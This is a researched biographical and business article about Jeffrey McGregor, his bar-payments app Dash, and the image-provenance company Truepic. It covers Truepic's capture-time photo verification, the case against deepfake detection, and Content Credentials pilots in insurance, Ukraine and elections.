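# Jeffrey McGregor: career and leadership of the image-authentication company Truepic

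## From restaurant payments to chief executive of Truepic

Jeffrey McGregor is an American technology entrepreneur and the chief executive of Truepic, a company in San Diego, California, that authenticates photos and videos. It sells mainly to businesses, such as insurers that want to verify photos submitted with claims. Before Truepic, he co-founded and ran Dash, a phone app for paying bar and restaurant bills, which he sold in 2016.

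There are two broad ways to check whether a picture is genuine. Detection means examining a finished file for signs of manipulation or AI generation. Provenance is a record of where a photo, video or other file came from and how it has changed since. The record includes metadata, such as the time, place and device of capture, and a digital signature shows whether anyone has tampered with it. Truepic works mainly with provenance. Its customers take pictures through its app, and Tech Brew (2021) reported that the company certifies them at capture rather than looking for fakes already in circulation.

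McGregor earned a bachelor's degree in information technology and informatics at Rutgers University in New Jersey and founded his first company, a web agency, while he was a student. Both facts come from *Jeffrey McGregor*, a biography on the site of the International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences (IADAS), which he joined in 2019. Zonebourse's *Jeffrey McGregor*, an entry in a French financial database, dates his graduation to 2010. It lists him as a system administrator at New York University's Stern School of Business from 2010 to 2012 and as the owner of Envious IT Solutions in 2012. Envious may have been the student web agency or a later venture; neither biography connects the two.

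### Dash

McGregor and Gennady Spirin, his former roommate at Rutgers, had the idea for Dash on New Year's Day 2011. They were out in New York, a bit hungover according to VentureBeat, and could not get the waiter's attention to pay. Almost immediately, they began patenting a way for a phone to communicate with a venue's till, for "opening, viewing, splitting, and paying a tab". After obtaining the patent, they joined Prolific Interactive's start-up accelerator in Brooklyn in January 2013 so they could work on the app full time. They closed a $700,000 seed round that July. At the end of the year, the company had four full-time employees, including the two founders, and ten part-timers, according to PhocusWire's *Startup pitch Dash brings split payments to the table*.

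The app went live in New York in November 2013, though Digital Commerce 360, which describes how it worked most fully, dates the launch to February 2014. A customer created a profile with a credit card, a photo and a default tip, and tapped "Check In" on arriving at a bar. Dash then sent the customer's name and photo to the venue's point-of-sale system, the software behind the till, usually through an iPad next to it. The bartender tapped the name to link it to a tab. Staff entered orders as they always had, and the running bill appeared on the customer's phone. The customer could split the bill with friends, pay for particular items, or close the tab and leave without speaking to anyone. If a customer left with the tab open, the app closed it once the phone was far enough away and added a 20% tip.

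McGregor pitched this to venues as a way to save time. He told McSweeney, in *Dash*, that waiting for a bill annoys one patron, but the bar has the same problem "30 or 40 or 50 times a night". He also argued that a card is never more exposed than when a badly paid server walks away with it. The early sales calls went poorly. *An Elegant Solution To The Most Annoying Problem With Eating Out*, a 2014 article by Lopez, quotes him as recalling that the restaurants he approached in 2011 "had no idea about mobile payments". PhocusWire's editors thought that even owners who knew about mobile payments would not want to train staff on another system unless many of their customers already used it. Several such systems were competing for the same venues, including TabbedOut of Austin and MyCheck of Israel.

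Figures from early 2015 suggest that Dash had found a niche in busy bars but was still little used elsewhere. Bars made up 70% of its clients. McGregor told Digital Commerce 360 that active users numbered "in the mid-five figures" at the end of January, and that half of those who paid with Dash once did so again. Monk's Pub in Chicago averaged 58 Dash customers a month. At Fulton Market Kitchen, also in Chicago, a managing partner said Dash accounted for about 4% of transactions. Use was much higher at the top venues, which Lopez said had 1,000 transactions a week. Dash took 2–3% of each payment, roughly what a credit card company charges. In 2013 it had planned to charge a subscription fee instead.

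By the time of the sale, VentureBeat reported in 2016, Dash was in use at about 250 bars and restaurants in New York, Washington, Atlanta and Miami, and on 50 university campuses. McGregor's later biographies make it sound larger. Both the IADAS page and Swiss Re's profile *Jeffrey McGregor* credit Dash with processing "millions of transactions for restaurants across 50 markets". That figure probably counts each campus as a market, since the number is the same. It cannot mean 50 cities, because VentureBeat listed only four. The list may be incomplete, as it omits Chicago, where Dash launched with 20 venues in October 2014, but adding Chicago makes only five. Dash's marketing director told Washington Square News' *Purchasing food made easier with mobile app* (2014) that it would enter 15 more markets in 2015, but the press covered only a few of those launches. PoPville (2015) reported the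 opening in Washington, with 17 venues, and Hypepotamus' *Dash Launches in ATL* reported the one in Atlanta, with more than 26.

The phrase "millions of transactions" also needs caution. McGregor told the photography magazine Kaptur that Dash "processed millions in transactions", which refers to a sum of money. Dash would have handled about 174,000 payments a year if all 250 venues had matched Monk's Pub, and 13 million if all had matched Dash's busiest bars, so a count in the millions is possible. But McGregor's wording is safer, because Dash had only about 60 venues in late 2014, and at ordinary bar prices even a modest number of payments adds up to millions of dollars.

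Reports of how much money Dash raised range from under $2 million, in VentureBeat, to $7 million, in MediaPost's *Reserve Acquires Dash, Payment Start-up* and PYMNTS's *Reserve Acquisition Brings Payments Into App*, which cites CrunchBase, a database of start-ups. The lower figure is more reliable because it matches the rounds that reporters covered as they happened: $700,000 in 2013 (Lopez gives $750,000) and $1.2 million in February 2014, for the total of $1.9 million that Hypepotamus reported. A 2024 speaker's biography in Visual 1st's *Re-establishing Trust in Visuals* credits McGregor with raising over $50 million in venture capital across his career. The start-up jobs site Wellfound lists $35.8 million for Truepic, which brings the total with Dash to less than $38 million. That leaves more than $12 million unexplained, though Truepic may have raised money that it never announced.

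### The sale to Reserve

Reserve, a restaurant-booking app that competed with OpenTable, bought Dash. Reserve's chief executive, Greg Hong, announced the purchase in a blog post on 1 April 2016. Dash was Reserve's fifth acquisition, and Reserve wanted its link to the till, which Reserve lacked. The announcement gave the example of a server who can recommend a dish based on whether the guest had the steak or the vegan special on the last visit. Reserve also got Dash's one patent and three pending applications. The Dash app stopped processing payments on the day of the announcement, and Reserve invited Dash users to download the Reserve app instead.

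Neither company disclosed the price, which matters a little for McGregor's reputation because the sale became his main credential. When M12, Microsoft's venture capital arm, invested in Truepic five years later, Wu (2021) introduced him in *Welcoming Truepic to the M12 portfolio* as someone with experience of "successfully founding and exiting a company". He did found and sell a company, but it is unknown whether the investors who put in $1.9 million made a profit.

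McGregor moved to Reserve along with Dash's product and engineering teams. No report of the sale gives his title or describes his work there, and none of his biographies mentions a job at Reserve. He stayed only briefly, since he had joined Truepic by that autumn. No known source places him at Dataminr, which sells real-time alerts drawn from public data, and the biographies name Dash as his earlier company.

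### Arrival at Truepic

Craig Stack, who had co-founded the finance business Life Credit Company, came up with the idea for Truepic. He told Xconomy for *Fake Photo Blocker*, its report on the launch of Truepic's app in May 2017, that several things had prompted him. His wife ran a matchmaking service and insisted on meeting clients in person because their photos were often decades out of date or did not look like them. People were using fake photos to sell Super Bowl tickets on Craigslist, and advertising homes on Airbnb that did not match the pictures. He also cited the doctored images of the 2016 presidential campaign. Stack wanted ordinary people to be able to show that a photo was unaltered.

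The same report describes McGregor as Truepic's chief executive and "a New York Web entrepreneur who joined the startup last fall", meaning the autumn of 2016. No published account mentions an earlier post at the company, though none says outright that he joined as chief executive. It is also unclear how he and Stack met. In the Kaptur interview, McGregor said only that after selling Dash he "partnered with Truepic's founder, Craig Stack, to help build & scale this company". One possible link is Michael Votto, a wine entrepreneur whose Wellfound profile lists him as an investor in and adviser to both Dash and Truepic, though he may equally have followed McGregor from Dash to Truepic.

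Published accounts conflict on whether McGregor is a founder of Truepic. FinSMEs' *Truepic Closes $1.75M Seed Funding* and socalTECH's *Truepic Finds $1.75M* (2017) both named Stack and McGregor as the founders when the company announced its first funding. socalTECH's *Truepic Finds $8M For Photo Verification Software* (2018) did the same. Zonebourse names Stack, McGregor and an engineer, Jason Lyons, as the founders. Wellfound lists McGregor under "Founders" but gives his title only as chief executive, while it lists Lyons as "Co-Founder & Lead Engineer".

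The evidence that McGregor was not a founder comes from people in a position to know. McGregor called Stack the founder, in the singular, as did Wu, who was joining Truepic's board at the time. Truepic's current team page, *Our story*, lists Stack as "Co-Founder & President", Lyons again as co-founder and lead engineer, and McGregor only as chief executive. The page misspells McGregor's first name, but a company is unlikely to forget that its chief executive founded it. The 2018 funding announcement suggests how the confusion could have started. Truepic (2018) gave Stack's title as "Founder & COO" and McGregor's as "CEO", but its standard closing paragraph gave the place and year of founding and then said that the company "is led by serial entrepreneurs Craig Stack and Jeff McGregor". A reporter condensing that sentence could easily turn two leaders into two founders, and socalTECH's item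 appeared the same day. Similar wording in 2017 would explain the earlier reports as well, though that is a guess. On balance, McGregor, who had founded Dash, was an early recruit to Truepic who ran the company from before its public launch.

Truepic has given two different years for its founding. The 2018 announcement gives 2016, which fits Xconomy's report that Stack founded the company "last year". *Trust what you see* (2024), an interview with McGregor on Qualcomm's blog, also gives 2016. But Truepic (2021) described itself as "Founded in 2015" when it announced a later funding round, and *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ibrahim, 2023), a written statement by a Truepic executive, has the company at work since 2015. Stack may have started on the idea in one year and set up the business in the next, but nobody at Truepic has explained the change in print. The earlier sources deserve slightly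 more weight because they were written closer to the events. If 2016 is right, McGregor arrived within months of the founding, which would help explain why some reporters counted him among the founders. If it was 2015, Stack and Lyons could have been at work for a year or more before he came.

McGregor was chief executive when Truepic launched its first app on 11 May 2017, with $1.75 million from individual investors (Truepic, 2017). He still held the post in January 2026, when Truepic quoted him on the appointment of former Walmart marketing chief Kerry Cooper as an adviser.

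## Photo verification and the case against relying on detection

Truepic's app, launched in May 2017, replaced the phone's built-in camera app. Truepic called itself a "digital notary for photos", according to The Next Web's *Truepic launches app that authenticates your pictures on the spot* (2017). A notary confirms who signed a document and when, but doesn't vouch for its contents, and the app did much the same for pictures.

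McGregor explained the process to Xconomy. When a user took a photo in the app, it immediately sent the photo to Truepic's server, which collected the metadata, saved a copy and assigned a six-digit code. The user could then export a watermarked version and post it on a dating site, in a classified ad or in a rental listing. The code and a web address appeared on the picture, so a viewer could look up the saved copy and compare the two. The watermark meant little without that comparison, because anyone could paste it onto a fake.

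The metadata identified the photographer as well as the time, place and device, according to Lifehacker Australia's *With This App, You Can Finally Trust Photos Again* (2017). A user can change a phone's clock or feed the phone a false location, so Truepic took the time from its own server. It checked the location by comparing the GPS reading with nearby Wi-Fi signals and air pressure, according to Digital Trends' *How a blockchain-based digital photo notary is fighting fraud and fake news*, an early interview with McGregor. He said the whole process took about 12 seconds from the press of the shutter.

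Finally, Truepic wrote a hash of the photo to the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different string. Because the hash was public, even Truepic could not swap the saved copy unnoticed.

The app could verify only pictures taken with it. Digital Trends explained that it could not verify an image shot on another camera and moved to the phone, although The Next Web described it as checking photos that users upload.

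### Controlled Capture

By the end of 2018 Truepic was calling its method "controlled capture". The first generation kept the design of the 2017 app and added more checks. It ran in Truepic Vision, which businesses use to request photos or videos from customers and check that they are authentic. According to Truepic, the app hashed the picture together with the phone's sensor readings, so a change to the location would be as detectable as a change to a pixel. The server then ran more than 20 tests, including one for signs that the photo showed another photo and one that searched for the same image online. Truepic stored the original with its test results and wrote the hash to Bitcoin, as before.

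Controlled Capture 2.0, a later version, moved most of this work onto the phone. The camera software creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private key, which never leaves the phone, signs photos, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. Truepic first verifies that nobody has tampered with the phone, then issues a certificate for the public key. When the user takes a picture, the software gathers the image, the location and a depth map, signs them with a trusted timestamp and embeds the signature in the file. The recipient can check the file without consulting a copy on Truepic's server.

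This version replaced the blockchain with certificates, which Truepic said were more widely deployed and easier to scale. McGregor had earlier told Kaptur that blockchain was the breakthrough "that makes Truepic possible today". The new files also followed an emerging open standard for provenance, a forerunner of Content Credentials.

### Funding and early users

Truepic's 2017 app was free for consumers. The company made its money from businesses, which paid a subscription for verification. It also offered an SDK, code that other companies build into their own apps. Insurers were the main target. Stack told Xconomy that fraudulent property and casualty claims came to roughly $34 billion, a figure from the Insurance Information Institute. Insurance and car-rental companies had tested the product privately before the launch.

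The investors behind the $1.75 million in seed money included the software entrepreneur Andrew "Flip" Filipowski, William Sahlman of Harvard Business School and Jeffrey Parker, a former chief executive of Thomson Financial. All three invested again in June 2018, when Truepic raised $8 million in a round that also included Dowling Capital Partners. Truepic said then that it had 16 full-time employees and that people had used its technology in over 100 countries. It had 25 employees by December, according to Axios' *Truepic acquires rival startup to combat deepfakes* (2018).

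The 2018 funding announcement named Reddit as a customer. Organisers of Reddit's "Ask Me Anything" sessions, in which the public questions a guest, used Truepic photos to confirm guests' identities. The two people quoted praising the product were moderators of that forum, one of them a practising lawyer, so it is unclear whether Reddit itself paid Truepic. Other users included Kopari Beauty, for before-and-after pictures, and the Antiquities Coalition, which was documenting threatened heritage sites in Nubia.

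The Syrian American Medical Society used the app to record conditions in Syria. Its president, Ahmed Tarakji, said that opponents had spent seven years dismissing genuine evidence on the pretext that it might have been manipulated. Mounir Ibrahim, a former American diplomat in Syria who had just joined Truepic as a vice-president, told Digital Trends that he had watched members of the United Nations Security Council do this. Al Jazeera later made several videos from footage that Syrians had verified with Truepic, according to MIT Technology Review's *Deepfake-busting apps can spot even a single pixel out of place* (2018).

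### McGregor's case against detection

In 2021, as Truepic announced another funding round, McGregor told Axios that looking for manipulation after capture is "not a viable path forward". Tech Brew repeated the remark and gave scale as his reason.

When fake photos are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more authentic photos than fakes. In 2018 Truepic put the number of smartphone photos uploaded to the internet at 1.8 billion a day. If one in a thousand were fake, a detector that caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged only 1% of authentic photos would catch about 1.6 million fakes a day. It would also raise about 18 million false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

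A single business would get far fewer false alarms. An insurer that received 10,000 photos a month would get about 100 from this detector, and its staff could look at each one. So the argument from scale is strong for social media but fairly weak for the insurers who were Truepic's best customers.

McGregor's colleagues and backers made other arguments that do apply to insurers. James Wu, whose firm led the 2021 investment, predicted in BusinessLIVE's *Truepic raises $26m in Microsoft-led funding round to fight fake images* (2021) that detection would "fall flat" because fakes keep improving. Sherif Hanna, then a Truepic vice-president, made a similar point in an interview with the Wharton School's Mack Institute. He added that someone can change a photo's date, time or location without leaving a trace. This second argument is a good one, because an old photo of real damage can support a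 false claim, and a detector that studies the pixels would not catch it.

Provenance also helps when people call a real picture fake, as in Syria. A signed record made at capture is positive evidence of authenticity, whereas a detector can show only that it found nothing suspicious, which a determined sceptic can dismiss.

Wu and Hanna both had a stake in Truepic, but researchers without one were also pessimistic about detection. Axios' *A digital breadcrumb trail for deepfakes* (2019) reported that most experts saw detection as a stopgap. Pawel Korus, an engineering professor at New York University, told Axios that forensics "was never reliable enough to begin with".

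### Truepic's own use of detection

Truepic had invested in detection three years before McGregor dismissed it. In its June 2018 announcement, the company said it was developing a way to identify deepfakes by analysing faces and the properties of objects, and planned to speed up the work. That December it bought Fourandsix Technologies, a forensics company in San Jose, for an undisclosed sum. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth computer scientist who had co-founded Fourandsix and already consulted for Truepic, joined Truepic's board of advisers.

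Each model of phone or camera compresses photos in its own way, and editing software compresses them differently when it saves them again. Fourandsix's main product, Izitru, checked for this mismatch. It worked only on still images. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had licensed the technology earlier that year.

When Truepic announced its purchase of Fourandsix, McGregor called Fourandsix's technology and expertise "the perfect complement" to Truepic's camera. Truepic planned a product that would check existing photos for fraud. It told Axios it needed an option for photos taken without its technology, and McGregor acknowledged that getting that technology into phones' own camera apps would probably take 10 years.

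Detection was also part of Controlled Capture. McGregor told Kaptur that Truepic used AI to spot fraudulent behaviour in the pictures it received, and that algorithms alone made the decisions because there were too many pictures for people to check. In 2021 Wu wrote that Truepic could find manipulation after capture with "proprietary detection algorithms". McGregor's remark of that year therefore makes most sense as a claim about using detection across the whole internet, since Truepic itself used detection as a second check on photos that came through its own camera.

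### What proof at capture leaves out

The most obvious gap in Truepic's verification is that it doesn't cover pictures taken without its technology. McGregor's long-term answer was to build the technology into phones and other cameras, which Farid thought realistic because a handful of companies make most of the cameras in use. Until then, Truepic could offer only detection for pictures taken other ways.

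Wide adoption of photo verification could do harm. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that trains people to use video, told Axios in 2019 that if verification became expected, it would exclude people in poorer countries, in rural areas and on modified phones, and might increase surveillance. WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019) raised similar concerns about people with older phones or patchy internet and GPS.

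Truepic has partly addressed privacy concerns. Users could choose to show only their general area, and version 2.0 no longer required them to upload pictures. The company told MIT Technology Review that it stored full images so that people in a war zone could delete the app and their photos immediately after documenting a scene. These measures don't help people whose phones cannot run the software, and those people will be worse off than before if viewers come to distrust unverified pictures.

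Photographing a screen or a print is a more direct attack. Truepic had promised businesses "100 percent confidence" in photos from its app at launch, but McGregor told Digital Trends that some early users took photos of other photos. A fraudster could find a picture of a crashed Honda Civic online, photograph it with the app and obtain a new image with genuine metadata. Truepic responded by testing whether the camera was facing a flat surface or a three-dimensional scene. McGregor said these tests worked "with a high degree of accuracy", but he gave no error rate. He also told Kaptur that Truepic could not disclose how its fraud tests worked, so outsiders have little evidence for judging their accuracy.

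These tests are a form of detection, and forgers can try to beat them too. But Truepic has an advantage over someone who receives only an image file, because it controls the camera software and can use the phone's other sensors. The depth map in version 2.0 should make a flat screen easier to spot.

No such test can tell whether a scene is staged. In *Authenticity from the attacker's perspective*, a talk on how forgers defeat authentication systems, Neal Krawetz listed staged and misrepresented pictures as kinds of fraud alongside altered ones. Truepic has no published answer to staging, but its technical claim is only that the file faithfully records what was in front of the camera, when and where. An insurance claimant who photographs a neighbour's dented car would get a genuine Truepic photo. The recorded time and place make some lies harder, since the claimant has to find a dented car,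 but the insurer still has to check whose car it is.

Buyers also have to trust Truepic. In 2018, Farid said proof at capture was "not bulletproof" and warned that companies selling it might put revenue ahead of security. Krawetz pointed out that an attacker can defeat a system that depends on one vendor by knocking the vendor offline or discrediting it. Version 2.0 reduces the risk from the vendor going offline, because the proof travels with the file.

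### Detection and provenance in 2026

Recent tests support McGregor's doubts about detection on the open internet. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The best was a general-purpose AI model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, which caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.57% of the real photos. The ten dedicated visual detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the real photos.

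At Gemini's false-alarm rate, 1.8 billion uploads a day would produce about 28 million false alarms. This estimate is rough because the genuine photos in the test came mostly from news and other public events, and ordinary snapshots may be easier or harder to judge. But the assumed false-alarm rate of 1% now looks too low for most detectors.

The general-purpose models did better partly because they can draw on facts about the world. One rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had information that the sign had survived the blaze. Such facts help with news pictures but are of little use for a photo of a stranger's kitchen ceiling.

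Ordinary handling of images makes detection harder still. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images altered by compression, blurring, colour changes and other processing. It scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real photo, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the hardest set of processed images, the best ready-made conventional detector scored 0.55, and the best one trained on the researchers' own data scored 0.75. Even mild processing sharply reduced performance, largely because the detectors began to flag real photos as fake.

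Detectors are more accurate in favourable conditions. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) estimated that proprietary detectors might be about 95% accurate when they know the AI generator and nobody is trying to fool them. They cited research in which off-the-shelf detectors were less than 70% accurate on difficult images. They recommended detection as a last resort for media that other safeguards miss, but also as the main defence against people who misuse open-source generators, whose output carries no provenance record. McGregor's 2021 position goes too far here, because a forger will not volunteer a signed record and somebody still has to examine the file.

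Microsoft has a stake in provenance technology, since it co-founded the C2PA standards body and its venture fund invested in Truepic. Even so, Young and colleagues acknowledged that a valid provenance record does not prove that the content is true, and that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high confidence because its owner may be able to tamper with it. They considered the problem more manageable on modern phones, which can report whether someone has modified them. Truepic's version 2.0 runs this kind of check before it issues a certificate.

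Farid has since moved towards detection. His company GetReal, which started in 2022, examines suspect files and looks for impostors on live video calls, where the person on the screen may have no reason to use a verified camera. He said in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* that the hardest part is keeping false alarms low, because people learn to ignore frequent ones, as they do car alarms. He expects detection to succeed on live calls before it succeeds on files, because a forger can spend all day perfecting a file but must fake a call in real time.

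One case in Yu and colleagues' collection is close to Truepic's own business. Someone in China had to show that a fire hazard outside a storefront was gone, and submitted a photo with two parked vehicles edited out. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. Requiring the photo to be taken with Controlled Capture should have blocked that edit, though the owner could still have moved the vehicles, taken the picture and parked them again.

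## Building provenance technology for the wider internet

From about 2021 to 2024, McGregor argued that phones, apps and AI generators should record the provenance of what they produce, and that Truepic should supply the technology to do it. Under this plan, a newspaper reader could check a photo from any phone, or learn that an image came from an AI generator, without having heard of Truepic.

### The 2021 funding round

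In September 2021 Truepic raised $26 million, more than twice the total funding it had previously announced. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, led the round, and Adobe, Sony's innovation fund, Hearst Ventures and individuals from Stone Point Capital also invested. Truepic (2021) said the money would help spread its camera technology across apps and smartphones worldwide. Several of the investors had a use for the technology at different stages between capture and publication, since Sony makes cameras, Adobe sells editing software and Hearst publishes newspapers and magazines.

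Truepic then had more than 100 business customers and partners, including Ford, the credit agencies Equifax and TransUnion, and the United Nations Capital Development Fund. It said revenue had grown by "over 300%" in 2020, or, as BusinessLIVE put it, quadrupled. Neither gave a dollar figure, so the growth may have started from a low base. BusinessLIVE linked the growth to the pandemic, when financial services moved online faster. Customers like these mostly wanted to check photos that people sent them, so their spending was weak evidence that anyone would pay to label pictures for the general public.

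### How Content Credentials work

A provenance record can follow a picture across the internet only if different companies' software can read it. In 2021 Truepic joined Adobe, Microsoft, Intel, the BBC and the chip designer Arm in founding the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes an open standard for such records. Records that follow the standard are called Content Credentials. *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that the coalition grew out of two earlier projects. Adobe led the Content Authenticity Initiative, and Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which dealt with disinformation in news.

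Suppose a journalist photographs a flooded street with a phone that supports the standard. The phone first records details such as the device, the time and, if the journalist allows it, the location. An AI generator would instead record that an algorithm made the image. The phone then adds a hash of the photo, which ties the record to that one file, and signs the record with a private key, much as Controlled Capture 2.0 does. It also attaches a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the holders of keys. When a reader opens the photo, the reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate authority on a list of trusted ones.

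If the newspaper crops the photo in software that supports the standard, the software adds a second signed record referring to the first, so the reader can follow the changes. If somebody alters the photo in other software, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. A successful check confirms who signed the file and that the signed parts have not changed since. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 review by the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, stresses that the standard only reads information somebody chose to put there and does not look for signs of AI.

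### What Truepic sold

The standard is free to use, and Adobe gives away software for writing and reading credentials, so Truepic sold the other tools and services a business would need. Truepic's *Content provenance for every business* lists a camera SDK called Lens, a signing service, and a script that checks credentials and displays them on a website. The company also ran its own certificate authority, generated keys securely, and checked that a device was sound before letting it sign. It compared itself to Red Hat, which built a business on paid support for the free operating system Linux.

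McGregor argued that paying was worthwhile because mistakes are easy to make and costly. He told Qualcomm in 2024 that "the details and the nuances matter, especially at this scale", and that customers valued a team that had already spent years on them. He also expected AI regulation to push companies towards the standard.

He told Hendrix that the service resembled the certificates that secure websites, except that Truepic issued a new certificate for every photo or video. Each would cost "fractions and fractions of a penny", because he wanted every piece of content on the internet to be signed. Truepic once estimated that people uploaded 1.8 billion photos a day. At a hundredth of a cent per certificate, signing all of them would bring in about $66 million a year, and signing 1% would bring in less than $700,000. The actual price may have been different, but certificates alone could support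 a company of Truepic's size only if they were very widely adopted.

### Ukraine, a labelled deepfake and Hugging Face

In an early project, Truepic and Microsoft built Project Providence, a system for recording war damage in Ukraine. Truepic's camera SDK added credentials to photos as they were taken. Ibrahim told American senators in November 2023 that a Ukrainian group, the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, had used the system to document more than 600 damaged cultural heritage sites. The group said prosecutors had opened at least ten investigations using the images. Those investigations are the most concrete result of any of these projects, though prosecutors might have opened the same cases with ordinary photos.

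Truepic turned to synthetic media in April 2023, when it and Revel.ai, a studio in Amsterdam, released a deepfake of the author Nina Schick, made with her permission, that carried Content Credentials. Truepic's *First Digitally Transparent “Deepfake” Video Charts Path to More Authentic Internet* (2023) presented the video as proof that AI companies could label their work as they created it. Viewers who moved the cursor over an icon in the corner of the video saw that it contained AI-generated content, that Revel.ai had made it, and when.

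Axios' *A convincing AI-made video that tells on itself* (2023) argued that labelling fakes helps little while most genuine video has no label, because viewers mainly want to know which videos are real. McGregor accepted that labels couldn't do much against deepfakes until most content had them. But he thought labelling AI content would educate the public and encourage other honest companies to do the same.

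The label was also easy to lose. McGregor explained to Hendrix that the icon disappears once the signature breaks. This is useful for a genuine news photo, because a missing icon can put the viewer on guard. But re-saving a labeled deepfake produces an ordinary-looking clip with no warning, so labels of this kind depend on the honesty of everyone who handles the file.

Even an unaltered copy of the video showed its icon only in a player that supported the standard. Truepic worked around this by distributing the video with its own embed code, but McGregor said the big platforms and browser makers were not yet taking part. He called them the one major missing piece and expected some to act only under pressure from legislators.

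That October, Truepic put two demonstrations on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One attached credentials to images from several AI generators. The other also added an invisible watermark, using technology from the company Steg.AI. According to Truepic (2023), the combination would help the provenance information survive compression and editing. The demonstrations showed that the method worked but don't seem to have drawn many users. Hugging Face later listed both as "sleeping", its term for demos shut down for lack of visitors, with 38 likes for the watermarked version and 18 for the other.

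### Qualcomm's chip and OpenAI's images

McGregor's plan depended most on phones, which take the great majority of photos. On 24 October 2023, at Qualcomm's annual summit in Hawaii, Truepic showed its software signing images inside the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, Qualcomm's new chip for expensive Android phones. The software ran in the chip's Trusted Execution Environment, which is isolated from the rest of the phone to make the signing keys harder for an attacker to reach. Truepic (2023) said that AI images made on the phone could carry credentials by default, while credentials for real photos would be optional.

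The chip made this possible, but phone makers still had to include Truepic's software. At the time of the 2024 interview, McGregor was still working to get it into flagship phones, which he called "the natural next phase of the journey". He and Qualcomm agreed that signing on the device was better than relying on apps and cloud servers, partly because users would not have to install anything.

Truepic scaled faster through AI generators. Ibrahim told a Senate subcommittee in November 2024 that Truepic's certificate authority backed the credentials on images from OpenAI's ChatGPT (*Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, 2024). Platforms such as LinkedIn and Facebook could recognise the certificate and tell users that AI had made the picture. Given ChatGPT's popularity, this probably put Truepic's certificates on more images than any of its other projects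 did. In October 2024, Truepic also produced what Ibrahim described as the first human-made video with Content Credentials on YouTube.

### The 2024 elections

In February 2024 Truepic was one of 20 companies to sign the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. It also supplied the camera for Microsoft's Content Integrity tools, which Truepic said would let campaigns and newsrooms capture authenticated pictures, video and sound.

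The German Marshall Fund, a policy organisation in Washington, tested image-signing technology with two news organisations, starting with the Mexican election of June 2024. German Marshall Fund (2024) called the trial the first use of such technology in global elections. The Canadian broadcaster CBC used Truepic's tool to sign images of the Mexican, Canadian, Indian and American elections, while the Mexican photo agency Obturador used Microsoft's. The signed pictures went into an online archive, which German Marshall Fund (2025) announced the following January. The announcement included no evidence on whether the credentials changed what readers believed.

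The largest number from Truepic's election work comes from an older project, which began in 2020 when Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, received free access to Truepic Vision as a grant (Ballotpedia, 2020). Truepic announced in June 2024 that the two organizations had verified more than 8,000 candidates (Truepic, 2024). Candidates who filled in Ballotpedia's questionnaire had to submit a photo of their identity document through Vision, so that nobody could pose as them. This worked because Ballotpedia could require every candidate to use Truepic's camera, as an insurer can with its customers, so it did not depend on phones, platforms or voters' software supporting the standard.

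A trial by the Carter Center, an American non-profit that observes elections, shows that the open standard was harder to use in the field. Its observers tried two camera apps in 2024, one free and one an unnamed commercial product, so the findings may not be about Truepic. The Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions*, an account by Ingo Boltz, who worked on the mission to Venezuela, reports that staff in a hurry often used the phone's ordinary camera instead. Sending a picture through WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal removed its credentials, as did saving it to an iPhone's camera roll. Websites for checking credentials sometimes failed to show the date or place correctly.

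Boltz's experience supports McGregor's view that signing belongs in the phone's own camera. He also argued against adding signatures later, because a signature from the Carter Center would convince only people who already trust it. A signature made at capture can persuade sceptics because it depends on the device rather than on the observers' word.

In January 2025 Arizona's Secretary of State began putting credentials on official images in a pilot with Microsoft and Truepic. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that one of those images passed the checks that month but failed them a year later, although the file had not changed, and attributed such failures partly to expired certificates. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential that lapses within a year is of little use for those records.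 Microsoft was also involved in the pilot, so the fault was not necessarily Truepic's.

### McGregor's market map

In October 2024 McGregor set out how he thought provenance fitted with rival methods. McGregor (2024), in *Introducing the Authenticity Market Map*, divided the business of proving things genuine into digital content and the physical world. For digital content he separated detection from "proactive" methods, which add or store information that people can check later. There were three of these:

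- provenance records, with Content Credentials as the best example;
- watermarks, visible or hidden marks in the content itself;
- fingerprints, identifiers stored elsewhere that let software recognise a copy.

The physical side covered barcodes, radio tags, identity checks on people, and virtual inspection, in which photos or video replace an in-person visit.

He thought the main advantages of provenance records were that they work across different companies' products and reveal tampering. But he also wrote that "no single solution will address every concern", and he included detection on the map as a separate way to estimate whether content is authentic. He had been much more dismissive of detection in 2021. His evidence that customers would pay came from outside the public internet. He observed that checking physical goods and identities was a much older business whose market value had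 already proved there was demand.

### Objections to Content Credentials

The most common complaint is that credentials are too easy to remove. Ibrahim conceded this to the Senate in 2024. As a remedy, he proposed wider adoption by browsers and phone makers as well as social media.

Another remedy is to combine methods, as Truepic had done on Hugging Face. Truepic's *Open source attribution* describes how, if the record is lost, software can read the hidden watermark and use it to recover a stored, signed version of the image. Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) guidance, written with the American, British and Canadian security agencies, covers a version called Durable Content Credentials, which also uses fingerprint matching. Combining methods makes accidental loss less serious, but it brings back a problem Ibrahim raised in 2023. Only software with the right decoder can read a watermark,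 and if the decoder becomes public, forgers can use it to add or remove marks.

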